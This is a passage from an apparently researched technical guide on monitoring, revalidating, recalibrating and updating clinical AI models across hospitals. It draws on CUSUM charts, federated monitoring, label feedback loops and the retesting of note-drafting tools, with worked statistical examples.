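The team then artificially changed the mix of patients. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect more patients over 65 until the increase reached 30%. The test also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in men with samples of 4,000 images, but no increase in men with samples of 500. A small hospital could take months to perform 4,000 chest X-rays.

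### Changes in the outputs

The simplest output to monitor is the alert rate. The example hospital admits about 192 patients a week, and its score produces alerts for 13.5% of them, or 26. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of √(192 × 0.135 × 0.865), or 4.7. A common rule sets limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, so a week with fewer than 12 alerts or more than 40 would trigger an alarm. Real admissions vary more than this, for example in winter, so the limits would have to allow for that.

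An alert-rate chart works well for detecting sudden technical faults. After a software update to the mammography equipment, recalls by the breast screening system described earlier tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies, the Royal College of Radiologists reports in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). A developer could notice such a jump within a day or two without knowing which women had cancer.

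The chart is much worse at detecting a change in how often alerts are correct. If the deterioration rate fell from 5% of admissions to 2%, the example hospital would get 22 alerts a week instead of 26. That is well within the limits, although the PPV would have dropped from 30% to 14%. Errors can also cancel out. If a model missed ten more ill patients and flagged ten more healthy ones, its alert rate would not change.

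Output alarms seem to be more selective than input alarms. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise, and gave them to two models. A monitor of the models' internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. When the researchers changed the internal numbers only in ways that had no effect on any output, the first monitor raised an alarm all six times and the second never did.

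Output signals were also better at predicting how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome) would worsen. But monitoring the model's internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC, so no single signal suits every purpose. The alterations were artificial and the models mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The six changes that had no effect are stronger evidence, because they show that an alarm can correctly detect a shift that does not hurt performance. Guan and colleagues complain that most drift research detects shifts without checking whether performance suffered.

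### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A model that predicts risks also predicts how often it will be right. At the example hospital, suppose the 1,350 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 30% and the 8,650 others an average of 1.2%. If those risks are well calibrated, about 400 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others will deteriorate. The developer can then estimate the PPV as 30%, and the sensitivity as

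(sum of predicted risks of flagged patients) ÷ (sum of predicted risks of all patients) = 400 ÷ 500 = 80%

An alarm goes off when such an estimate falls below a limit set in advance, perhaps weeks before the outcomes are known.

The predicted probabilities of neural networks are usually too confident, so the developer must first correct them using labelled cases. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that one correction for all patients is not enough, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, makes a separate correction for each possible answer. Across 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks and by more than half for outlining structures in images. *Detecting Performance Degradation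 under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a drop in a model's confidence was a more direct sign of lost accuracy than a change in its inputs.

Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how images are acquired, where this approach has a good chance of working. It fails under concept shift because the model keeps predicting the old risks, so the estimated PPV does not change. This kind of check would have missed EuroSCORE's growing overestimation of deaths after heart surgery.

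A developer can also use other models to check a model's results. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a group of models that check a brain-haemorrhage detector scan by scan, so that a radiologist knows which results to doubt. This doesn't rely on one model's confidence, but it misses any error that all the models share.

### A chart for recorded outcomes

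Once outcomes are available, the developer can compare the model's real performance with its performance at validation. Waiting for a quarterly audit wastes time, so many monitoring schemes use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which changes with every new case. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the developer takes each patient who deteriorated, in order, and updates a running total:

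*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

- If the model missed the patient, *w* = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = +0.405.
- If the model flagged the patient, *w* = ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134.

Each *w* measures how much better the case fits a sensitivity of 70% than one of 80%. While sensitivity is 80%, five patients typically include one miss and four successes. Their *w* values add up to −0.13, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 70%, ten patients typically include three misses and seven successes. Their *w* values add up to +0.28, so the total climbs until it crosses a limit, *h*, and triggers an alarm.

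A lower *h* detects a fall sooner but gives more false alarms. With *h* = 3, the chart would detect a fall to 70% after about 80 deteriorating patients on average, and would give a false alarm about once every 800 such patients. At the example hospital, that means two months to detect a real fall and a false alarm about every 19 months.

The chart is only as good as the recorded outcomes, which can arrive late or make a useful alert look like an error.

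### Fifty hospitals together

A simple test of whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70% needs 109 deteriorating patients, which the example hospital takes almost three months to collect. Fifty such hospitals together have 25,000 deteriorating patients a year, so they collect 109 in under two days. This faster collection is even more useful for subgroups.

| Fall in sensitivity | One hospital | Fifty hospitals pooled |
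|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 70% everywhere | Under 3 months | Under 2 days |
| From 80% to 70% in a tenth of patients everywhere, tested separately | Over 2 years | 16 days |
| From 80% to 60% at one hospital only | 3 weeks at that hospital | About 2½ years |

These times exclude any delay in recording outcomes. The last row shows how pooling can hide a decline at one hospital. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% at one hospital in fifty, the pooled sensitivity falls only to 79.6%. A developer would need about 62,000 deteriorating patients to detect the drop in the pooled data, but only 29 to detect it in that hospital's own data.

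A developer therefore needs a separate chart for each hospital as well as a pooled one. Grouping hospitals by what they have in common also makes sense. If a scanner update affects ten of the fifty hospitals, those ten together collect 109 cases in about eight days. To form such groups, the developer has to know what equipment and which version of the model each hospital uses. The Royal College of Radiologists explains that British hospitals must already keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version of each product.

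Pooling also allows fast detection with few false alarms. With *h* = 3, a pooled CUSUM chart would give a false alarm every 12 days. Raising *h* to 8 would reduce that to about one every six years, and the chart would still detect a fall to 70% shared across hospitals in about four days.

A large pool could even help developers evaluate alerts that prevent the outcomes they predict. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients and using their outcomes to measure its accuracy. Suppose the fifty hospitals withheld alerts for 5% of patients. They would have 109 deteriorating patients without alerts after about a month, compared with more than four years at one hospital. But if nurses normally prevent half of the deteriorations the score flags, an alert would have prevented about 44 of those cases. The paper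 raises this ethical objection, which becomes stronger once clinicians rely on the tool. A silent run before launch provides similar evidence without taking anything away from patients, but it only covers patients from that period.

### Two hundred false alarms

Monitoring more hospitals and measures produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 20 measures at each of 200 hospitals every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. Even if nothing has changed, about 200 of the 4,000 tests will raise an alarm each month. Few teams could investigate them all, and a real problem would be hard to find among them.

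The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.00125% chance of a false alarm, and most months will pass without a false alarm from any test. But the example hospital would need about 430 deteriorating patients instead of 109 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, which would take more than ten months.

A more practical method limits the share of alarms that are false. The developer sorts the 4,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

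*k*th p-value ≤ (*k* ÷ 4,000) × 10%

The developer then investigates the first *k* results. If the tests are independent, no more than 10% of the alarms will be false on average, so a list of 30 should contain at most about three false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends versions of this method that work continuously as new data arrive.

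They also want developers to decide beforehand how large a fall matters. If *M*₀ is the performance before deployment, *M*₁ the performance now and τ the largest acceptable loss, the test should raise an alarm only when there is good evidence that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

Without such a margin, a large pool of hospitals can detect declines that hardly anyone would want to act on. Fifty hospitals, for example, could detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 79% within five months. A second test checks whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum, regardless of its starting level.

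Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift in the data and, if there is one, testing for a loss of performance and then looking for the patients it affects. Keeping the two tests separate is sensible because it stops developers from treating every shift as a failure. Waiting for a shift before measuring performance is less convincing, because their test for a changed link between inputs and outcomes needs labels, and a developer who has labels can measure performance straight away. They argue for the method without trialling it, and they do not cover generative tools.

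### Choosing cases for experts to review

Many image classifiers and all note-drafting tools lack a reliable recorded outcome, so experts have to judge a sample of cases. The sample limits what the developer can learn. For example, reviewing only the scans a model flagged shows its PPV but none of the cases it missed.

Suppose the example hospital's figures came from an image classifier that flagged 1,350 scans and left 8,650 unflagged. Radiologists review 300 of each, chosen at random, and find disease in 89 of the flagged scans and three or four of the unflagged ones. Scaled up to all the scans, that is about 400 cases caught and 100 missed, a sensitivity of 80%. A few scans can change this estimate considerably, since finding two missed cases would have given 87% and finding five would have given 74%. Fifty hospitals that each reviewed 300 unflagged scans would together find about 170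 missed cases, enough for a good estimate.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged scans becomes essential if nobody would otherwise look at them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not yet allow. Hospitals could not then find errors by comparing the software's report with a radiologist's, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software calls normal.

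Where radiologists read every scan, their disagreements with the software are an easy way to identify cases that need a second look. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a tool for detecting collapsed lungs whose rate of disagreement with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between audits. That rise should prompt a review of the affected cases, but it isn't enough to tell whether the software or the radiologists got worse.

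The sample also has to reflect the hospital's current mix of patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that reviews 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. Suppose 10% of the alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, so the overall error rate is 11%. If the mix reverses, the real rate rises to 19%, but the monthly sample still shows 11%.

Experts' time is scarce, so a developer may prefer to send them the cases the model is least certain about. Dolin and colleagues favour such methods because they find problems with fewer labels. The developer has to correct for the selection afterwards, since a sample of hard cases makes any model look worse than it is. Selecting only uncertain cases will also miss errors the model makes with confidence, which is a good reason to keep part of the sample random.

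Some developers use a second AI model to judge generated notes, and this judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If the scores change, the judge has changed. Old cases cannot show whether the judge is reliable on current patients, so clinicians should also review new cases, some chosen at random and some high-risk, including outputs that the judge rejected.

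### Monitoring without moving patient records

All of this requires data from hospitals, which may be unable or unwilling to send patient records to a company. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expects developers to track drift and hospitals to check that a tool is safe in their workflow. But it warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations.

With federated monitoring, patient records stay at the hospital. Each hospital runs the same calculation on its own computers and sends the developer only the totals. For a PSI, it sends the number of patients in each bin, and for an alert rate, it sends two counts. For sensitivity, it reports how many patients deteriorated and how many of those the model had flagged, and the developer adds up the numbers from all the hospitals. A pooled AUROC is harder to calculate because it compares patients from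 different hospitals, but the developer can approximate it if each hospital counts how many patients with and without the condition have scores in each of a series of narrow bands. The main drawback is that the developer sees only totals, so someone at the hospital has to open a missed patient's record to find out what went wrong.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring across two NHS trusts in a simulation with old chest X-rays, 898 at one and 564 at the other. The system monitored two commercial AI products, and results reached a central dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the London company behind the system.

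At the first trust, the input monitor flagged 78 X-rays as unusual. Most had problems such as poor positioning, or showed implants or medical devices. The number itself means little, because the method set its limit so that almost a tenth of the images would exceed it, and it would flag about the same share of any similar batch.

For outputs, the researchers used a version of the CUSUM chart that needs no outcomes. From early cases, they estimated how likely each product was to report a given finding in a patient of a given age and sex. The chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive report had doubled or halved. To set limits with a false-alarm chance of about 5%, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed. Most findings were stable. Three charts signalled a change for one product, and one chart did for the other. The study did not correct for the number of charts,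 so some or all of these may be false alarms. It also did not check the reports against the true diagnosis, so it could not show whether either product had become less accurate.

The third part measured how often readers accepted the software's results. Four readers at each trust judged 180 X-rays each in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed level at the first trust but rose at the second, at a rate that would take it from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. Readers there may have come to rely on the software too much, or they may have learned when it was right. No individual reader's change crossed the control limits.

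FAMOS set out to test whether two hospitals could run such a system and share only totals, and it showed that they could. It did not show that the system catches a failing model, because nobody knew whether either model was failing. The software kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost the second trust's input and output results because they extracted the data too late. Some outcomes in Kopanitsa's study took up to eight weeks to arrive, and a system with the same setting would have deleted the matching predictions before anyone could check them.

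## How developers retest, update and withdraw a model

A monitoring alarm is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't settle whether hospitals should keep using it. To decide that, the developer revalidates the deployed model by testing it again on new data against limits set in advance, and then keeps, changes or withdraws it. Revalidation seems to be rare. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and recalibration is seldom funded.

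### Fresh cases and fixed limits

Developers can retest a model on a set date or after an alarm. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes a model of hospital deaths that the US veterans' health system recalibrates every year and uses to find hospitals where more patients die than expected. Scheduled retests can catch faults that the monitors miss, while an alarm allows a quicker response. Developers can sensibly use both, and also retest after a known change such as a new scanner or treatment guideline.

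Suppose the developer of the example deterioration score supplies it to fifty hospitals, each with 10,000 admissions, and deterioration has fallen from 5% of admissions to 2% at all of them. The developer collects records of recent admissions from hospitals that differ in size, patients and equipment, leaving out any case used for training. The sample must include patients whom the score did not flag, and the scores must have been calculated before doctors began treatment.

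Revalidation needs more cases than monitoring. Monitoring checks for evidence that performance has fallen, but revalidation should require evidence that performance is still good enough, because a small sample can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the lowest acceptable sensitivity is 75% and the true figure is 80%. By the formula used earlier for a fall in sensitivity, the developer needs about 440 deteriorating patients for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above the limit. The fifty hospitals collect that many in 16 days. Collecting them would take over five months for a subgroup with a tenth of the patients, and more than two years at a single hospital.

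The developer should write down the limits before it sees any results, since it will otherwise be tempted to choose limits that the model passes. A revalidation of the example score might look like this:

| Check | Limit | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | At least 75% | 80% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, worst hospital | At least 65% | 71% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, patients over 80 | At least 70% | 62% | Fail |
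| PPV, all patients | At least 20% | 14% | Fail |
| Events observed ÷ events predicted | 0.8 to 1.25 | About 0.5 | Fail |

The limit for a single hospital is looser to allow for chance variation. If each hospital contributes 100 deteriorating patients and the score works equally well everywhere, the lowest result among the fifty hospitals will still be about 71%.

### Finding the cause

Before changing the model, the developer should look for faults in the data and software. It can run last year's stored inputs through the current software and check that the scores match the old ones. If they don't, the software has changed. It can also compare missing values, units and equipment between hospitals. If one laboratory's new kit reads 5% higher, converting its results solves the problem, while retraining could build that laboratory's error into a model used by fifty hospitals.

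Guan and colleagues compare correcting a model without knowing the cause of its errors to treating a patient without a diagnosis. They cite a pneumonia risk model that performed worse at a new hospital. Researchers diagrammed how the variables affected one another and linked the drop in performance to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care.

The example score seems to have two problems. Its PPV and calibration have worsened while its sensitivity is unchanged, which fits label shift. The developer can check this by grouping patients by predicted risk. If the odds of deterioration have fallen by the same factor in every group, the disease has become rarer. If they have fallen in only some groups, the link between inputs and outcome has probably changed. The low sensitivity in patients over 80 has a different cause, because it was already 62% before anything shifted.

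### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it changes | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | The score at which staff get an alert | The model still ranks patients well but produces too many or too few alerts | Fewer false alerts mean more missed patients |
| Recalibration | The predicted risks | The event rate has changed for everyone | It can hide errors that differ between kinds of patient |
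| Retraining | The model's internal numbers | The link between inputs and outcome has changed | New errors, especially if the labels are poor |
| Narrower use | The patients or hospitals the model covers | The model fails in one identifiable group | That group gets no alerts |
| Withdrawal | Whether the model runs at all | The harm outweighs the benefit, or nobody can find the cause of a serious fault | Staff lose the correct alerts too |

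*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing the simplest update that is accurate enough. In simulations, the test generally selected no update when nothing had changed, and at most a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had changed. It selected a shift in all the predicted risks when the event rate changed, and retraining when the link between inputs and outcome changed. On real admissions of US veterans, small samples led the test to select simpler updates than later results seemed to justify. A developer who uses the test with few new cases may therefore only recalibrate a model that needs retraining.

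Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy, but it can make the model fail a different check. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 68% of deteriorating patients and leave 95% of the others unflagged. Each hospital would have 136 true alerts and 490 false ones a year, instead of 160 and 980. The PPV would rise from 14% to 22% and pass, but the sensitivity would fall below its limit. The change would still be an improvement for clinicians who accept nine false alerts per true one, because the net benefit would rise from 51 true alerts to 82. Lowering the sensitivity limit now would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance. Developers could have avoided this conflict by setting a limit on net benefit at the start.

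Narrowing a model's use also carries risk. If the developer excludes patients over 80, nurses lose alerts that find 62% of those who deteriorate. Excluding them makes sense if staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, because staff would then be falsely reassured about the 38% the model misses. If nurses watch these patients just as closely anyway, an imperfect alert may be better than none.

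Hospitals can withdraw a model faster than a developer can repair it. Guan and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and caused false alerts. A hospital that switches off a deterioration score can go back to a points system that staff calculate by hand, but only if they still know how to use it.

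### Recalibration by formula

The usual recalibration formula works on the log odds of each predicted risk:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the old predicted risk and *p*′ the new one. The number *a* moves all the risks up or down, and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. The developer estimates *a* and *b* from the outcomes of recent patients.

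When the deterioration rate falls from 5% to 2%, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:49. Every patient's odds should be multiplied by 19 ÷ 49, or 0.39. The natural logarithm of 0.39 is −0.95, so *a* = −0.95 and *b* = 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by 0.39 gives 0.097, which is a risk of about 9%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 28%.

Changing *b* corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%. The intensive care model in Kopanitsa's study has a slope of 0.71. With *b* set to that value and *a* = 0, a predicted 80% becomes 73% and 5% becomes 11%.

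As long as *b* is positive, the formula keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the number of alerts may change. If a hospital alerts staff at a predicted risk of 10%, only patients whose old prediction was above 22% will trigger an alert after the shift from 5% to 2%. A developer that describes such an update only as a correction of the risks has changed the alert threshold without telling anyone.

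Recalibration fails when the error differs between patients with the same predicted risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 30%, and half of them now receive a treatment that halves their risk. The treated patients have a real risk of 15% and the others still have a risk of 30%, so 225 patients deteriorate. Recalibration gives everyone a risk of 22.5%, which matches the average but is too high for the treated patients and too low for the others. The developer has to retrain the model with the treatment as an input to separate the two groups. Recalibration also can't correct the score's poor ranking of patients over 80, because it adjusts all patients with the same score in the same way.

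Retraining a model may add little. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a lung surgery model in three ways for patients in China. The first changed only the constant in the formula, from −2.465 to −3.119. The second also multiplied every weight by about 1.34, and the third re-estimated all the weights. All three gave adequate calibration, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.703 at most. But the third method changed the weight for opening the chest from +0.497 to −0.917, so opening the chest now lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. That could reflect a real difference in how these surgeons chose patients, or it could be chance, and a surgeon would want to know which before relying on the new version.

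Retraining can also make a model worse. Guan and colleagues warn that it may lose its ability to recognise rare diseases or small groups of patients that the new data hardly include. The test cases should therefore include some of these patients. The developer also has to decide how far back the new training data should go, because recent patients reflect current care but are fewer. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients for its COVID-19 models, which had to keep up with a fast-changing disease.

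### Releasing a new version

The new version first runs silently at a few hospitals while the old one continues to alert staff. According to Yousef and colleagues, a silent run can test several things under normal working conditions, including accuracy on incoming cases, speed and whether the hospital's data fit the software. A silent run cannot show whether the new output helps clinicians make better decisions or work faster, because they never see it.

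Comparing the two versions during a silent run favours the new one, because nurses see only the old version's alerts. When they act on an alert and prevent a deterioration, that alert looks false. Patients flagged only by the new version get no such help, so its correct warnings still look correct. The developer should therefore analyse patients flagged by both versions separately from those flagged by only one.

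A staged release limits the damage from any flaw the developer has missed. At a deterioration rate of 2%, five of the fifty hospitals together see 1,000 deteriorating patients a year. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% requires 109 such patients, which these hospitals take about 40 days to see, so the first stage should last at least that long. A problem confined to a small subgroup may still go unnoticed until more hospitals have the update.

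Before its turn to update, each hospital should receive a notice with the new version number, the reason for the change, the test results by subgroup and the number of alerts to expect. The software should store the version number with every prediction so that people can later tell which version missed a patient. The developer also has to keep the old version ready to run so that a hospital can go back to it within hours.

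Clinicians may be the first to notice a problem. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls for doctors to send developers structured feedback as part of their routine work. This would be especially useful in the first stage, when a developer can still reply to every report.

### Evidence that updating works

The best evidence comes from US veterans' hospitals. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of maintaining a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The comparison covered 90,295 procedures over six years.

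| Approach | Updates | Injuries observed ÷ injuries predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0.75 |
| Retraining every year | Five retrainings | 0.94 |
| Updating after an alarm | One retraining, two recalibrations | 1.01 |

Updating after an alarm gave the best calibration with fewer changes. Calibration mattered because the health system used the model to judge quality of care. With the unchanged model, most of the system's 18 regions seemed to have fewer injuries than expected. With either kind of updating, 16 regions performed as expected and two were getting worse, a decline that the unchanged model had hidden.

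Other comparisons mostly had similar results. Tanner (2024) tested scheduled and alarm-driven updating of a model that predicts five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, and over ten years both did better overall than not updating it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, and that retraining never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well.

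More frequent retraining does not necessarily help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency department visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 every three months. The unchanged model's AUROC was higher in those years than in training (0.860), so a developer that tracked only the AUROC would have seen no reason to retrain, even though the model's average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

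Updating can improve a model overall without making it fairer. The largest of these studies, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), trained three models on veterans' operations from 2013 and followed them through 2023, covering 1.74 million operations. An alarm for worsening calibration triggered two recalibrations of the model for death within 30 days, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Recalibration kept the predicted risks accurate, but it restored the share of patients classified correctly only for the readmission model, and that model's sensitivity fell below its starting level.

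The pneumonia model's accuracy had declined more for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap. Recalibration corrected the predicted risks more for men, who had ten times as many operations as women in the data, so in later years the calibration gap between men and women was wider than it would have been without the update. For readmission, in contrast, updating brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to about its original size. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and with so many comparisons some of the trends may be due to chance. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat the subgroup tests after every update, however small.

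The evidence that updating improves predictions is fairly strong, but nobody has shown how much patients benefit. All these studies reran models on old records, and none randomly assigned hospitals to an updated or an unchanged model to compare patient outcomes. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that universities reward new models and have no systematic science of retraining existing ones.

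### Retraining on labels the model has changed

Rerunning old records also does not reveal a danger that arises only when clinicians act on a model. If alerts help nurses at the example hospital prevent 200 deteriorations, the records will show 200 patients with dangerous vital signs labeled "did not deteriorate". A model retrained on those labels will assign a lower risk to such vital signs and may not flag the next patient who has them.

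Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used intensive care records to simulate retraining a model after staff had acted on its warnings. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and simulated its use in the next period. They then changed the label from "died" to "survived" for a chosen share of the model's correct warnings, as if staff had saved those patients, and retrained it. When staff saved the patient after only 5% of correct warnings, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

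That drop is surprisingly large for such a small change in the labels, and it may be an extreme. Specificity varied a lot from one period to the next, and its average over all the retrainings fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48. The simulation also assumed that up to 1% of the patients correctly classified as low-risk died because staff neglected them, which may account for part of the loss. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

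One developer's model can also distort the labels used to train another's. In a second simulation, a hospital used a model that warned of kidney injury, and a developer later built a model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented the injury, the data no longer included 185 of those deaths, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its developer might not know that the hospital used the first model.

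Labels can also change in the opposite direction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts death. If doctors believe the prediction and give only palliative care, the patient may die, and the record will show that the model was right. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays. Each time the model wrongly predicted death, they changed the label to "died" and later updated the model on the altered data. The false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising with repeated updates, while the AUROC stayed stable.

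Their results make it harder to decide whether to update a model. A model that they updated every year did better than one they never updated when the labels were unaltered, but worse when the labels had been altered. Retraining on the most recent year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new record system. Retraining on all the data slowed the damage because the original labels were still correct.

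Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case, and few doctors would abandon a patient because of a score. The damage was smaller when the simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time. But a milder version could still occur if the label counts precautionary transfers to intensive care, because retraining would then teach the model that its false alarms were correct.

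Developers can reduce the problem but probably not remove it. Adam and colleagues had the most success when they excluded every patient the model had flagged from the new training data. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose care the model had changed, or marking them in the data, but neither method fully restored the lost specificity. Both methods require a record of which alerts staff acted on. ACP Internist reports that the researchers recommend keeping such a record and want developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it. Data from before launch, including any silent run, are especially valuable because no alert has affected the labels, but these data also become outdated.

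### Retesting generative tools

To retest a tool that drafts notes, the developer needs a fixed reference set of recordings and charts for which clinicians have listed the facts a good draft must contain. The set should include cases that have caused trouble, such as long silences, ambiguous abbreviations and drugs whose dose nobody mentions. The developer reruns the whole set whenever it changes the prompt, the foundation model, the speech model or the rules for selecting notes. It should run each case several times because the drafts vary from run to run.

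Clinicians then grade the drafts without knowing which version produced them. They mark invented details, omissions and wrong attributions, and rate how much harm each could do. Both versions draft the same cases, so developers can compare the number of cases where only the old version makes a serious error with the number where only the new one does. Suppose in 300 cases the new version corrects 15 serious errors and introduces five. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 2% of the time. An invented insulin dose may matter more than 15 omissions, so someone should still read the five new errors.

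A developer can rerun the tests only if it knows that something has changed. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) lists silent vendor updates among the problems that medicine still lacks mature safeguards against. Version pinning partly addresses this problem. The developer asks the foundation model's supplier for one named, dated version and switches to a newer one only after it has passed the tests. This guards against unannounced changes like those that may have altered GPT-4's answers to the radiology questions.

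Pinning a model version gives the developer time to test a replacement, but it only delays the switch because suppliers retire old versions. A pinned model's knowledge also goes out of date unless the developer adds information about new drugs and guidelines to the prompt. Even an unchanged tool can get worse if clinicians start to use it differently, for instance for telephone calls with poor sound. Testing on the reference set won't detect this, so clinicians also need to grade a fresh random sample of current notes.

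### One update for fifty hospitals

An update that helps on average can still harm one hospital. Suppose deterioration has fallen to 2% at 49 of the fifty hospitals but is still 5% at the other. If the developer applies *a* = −0.95 everywhere, the pooled results will improve, but patients at that hospital with a real risk of 20% will get a predicted risk of 9%, and some of them will no longer trigger an alert.

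This is the best argument for recurring local validation, which Youssef and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a replacement for external validation. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly while it is in use. Epic's second sepsis model supports their case, because it needed very different thresholds at four health systems. Siontis and colleagues likewise want updates tailored to each site.

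Small hospitals cannot do this alone. At the rate they recorded sepsis, the two small Massachusetts hospitals mentioned earlier would need more than ten years to collect 440 cases between them. A sensible compromise is for the developer to test the model's ranking and subgroups on pooled data, and to estimate *a* separately for each hospital with help from the others:

*a* used = *w* × *a* from this hospital + (1 − *w*) × *a* from all hospitals

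The weight *w* is roughly *v* ÷ (*v* + 1/*n*), where *n* is the hospital's number of events and *v* measures how much the true values of *a* vary between hospitals. If *v* is 0.09, a hospital with 200 events gets a weight of 0.95, so its correction comes almost entirely from its own data. A hospital with ten events gets a weight of 0.47, so slightly more than half of its correction comes from other hospitals' data.

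Local adjustment gives the developer more to test at each update, since fifty hospitals may end up with fifty sets of thresholds and corrections. Hospitals should also be able to postpone an update that fails their own test. But if many hospitals postpone, the developer has to maintain old versions for years, as has happened with Epic's first sepsis model.

### Test sets that wear out

A developer that keeps reusing the same test cases will gradually fit its model to them, even if it never trains on them. Suppose it tests 20 new versions on the same 500 deteriorating patients, and every version has a true sensitivity of 80%. Chance would typically move each result by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 83%, and the developer would release it as an improvement, though its sensitivity on new patients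 would still be 80%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every version the developer tries.

The same thing happens when a developer rewrites a prompt until all 300 cases in its reference set pass. The developer should revise the prompt using one set of cases and keep another only for the final test before release. With language models, there is a further risk that the test questions were in the training text. Kishore and Navaneethan consider this plausible for the public medical exams that companies quote, so private cases make better tests as long as they stay private.

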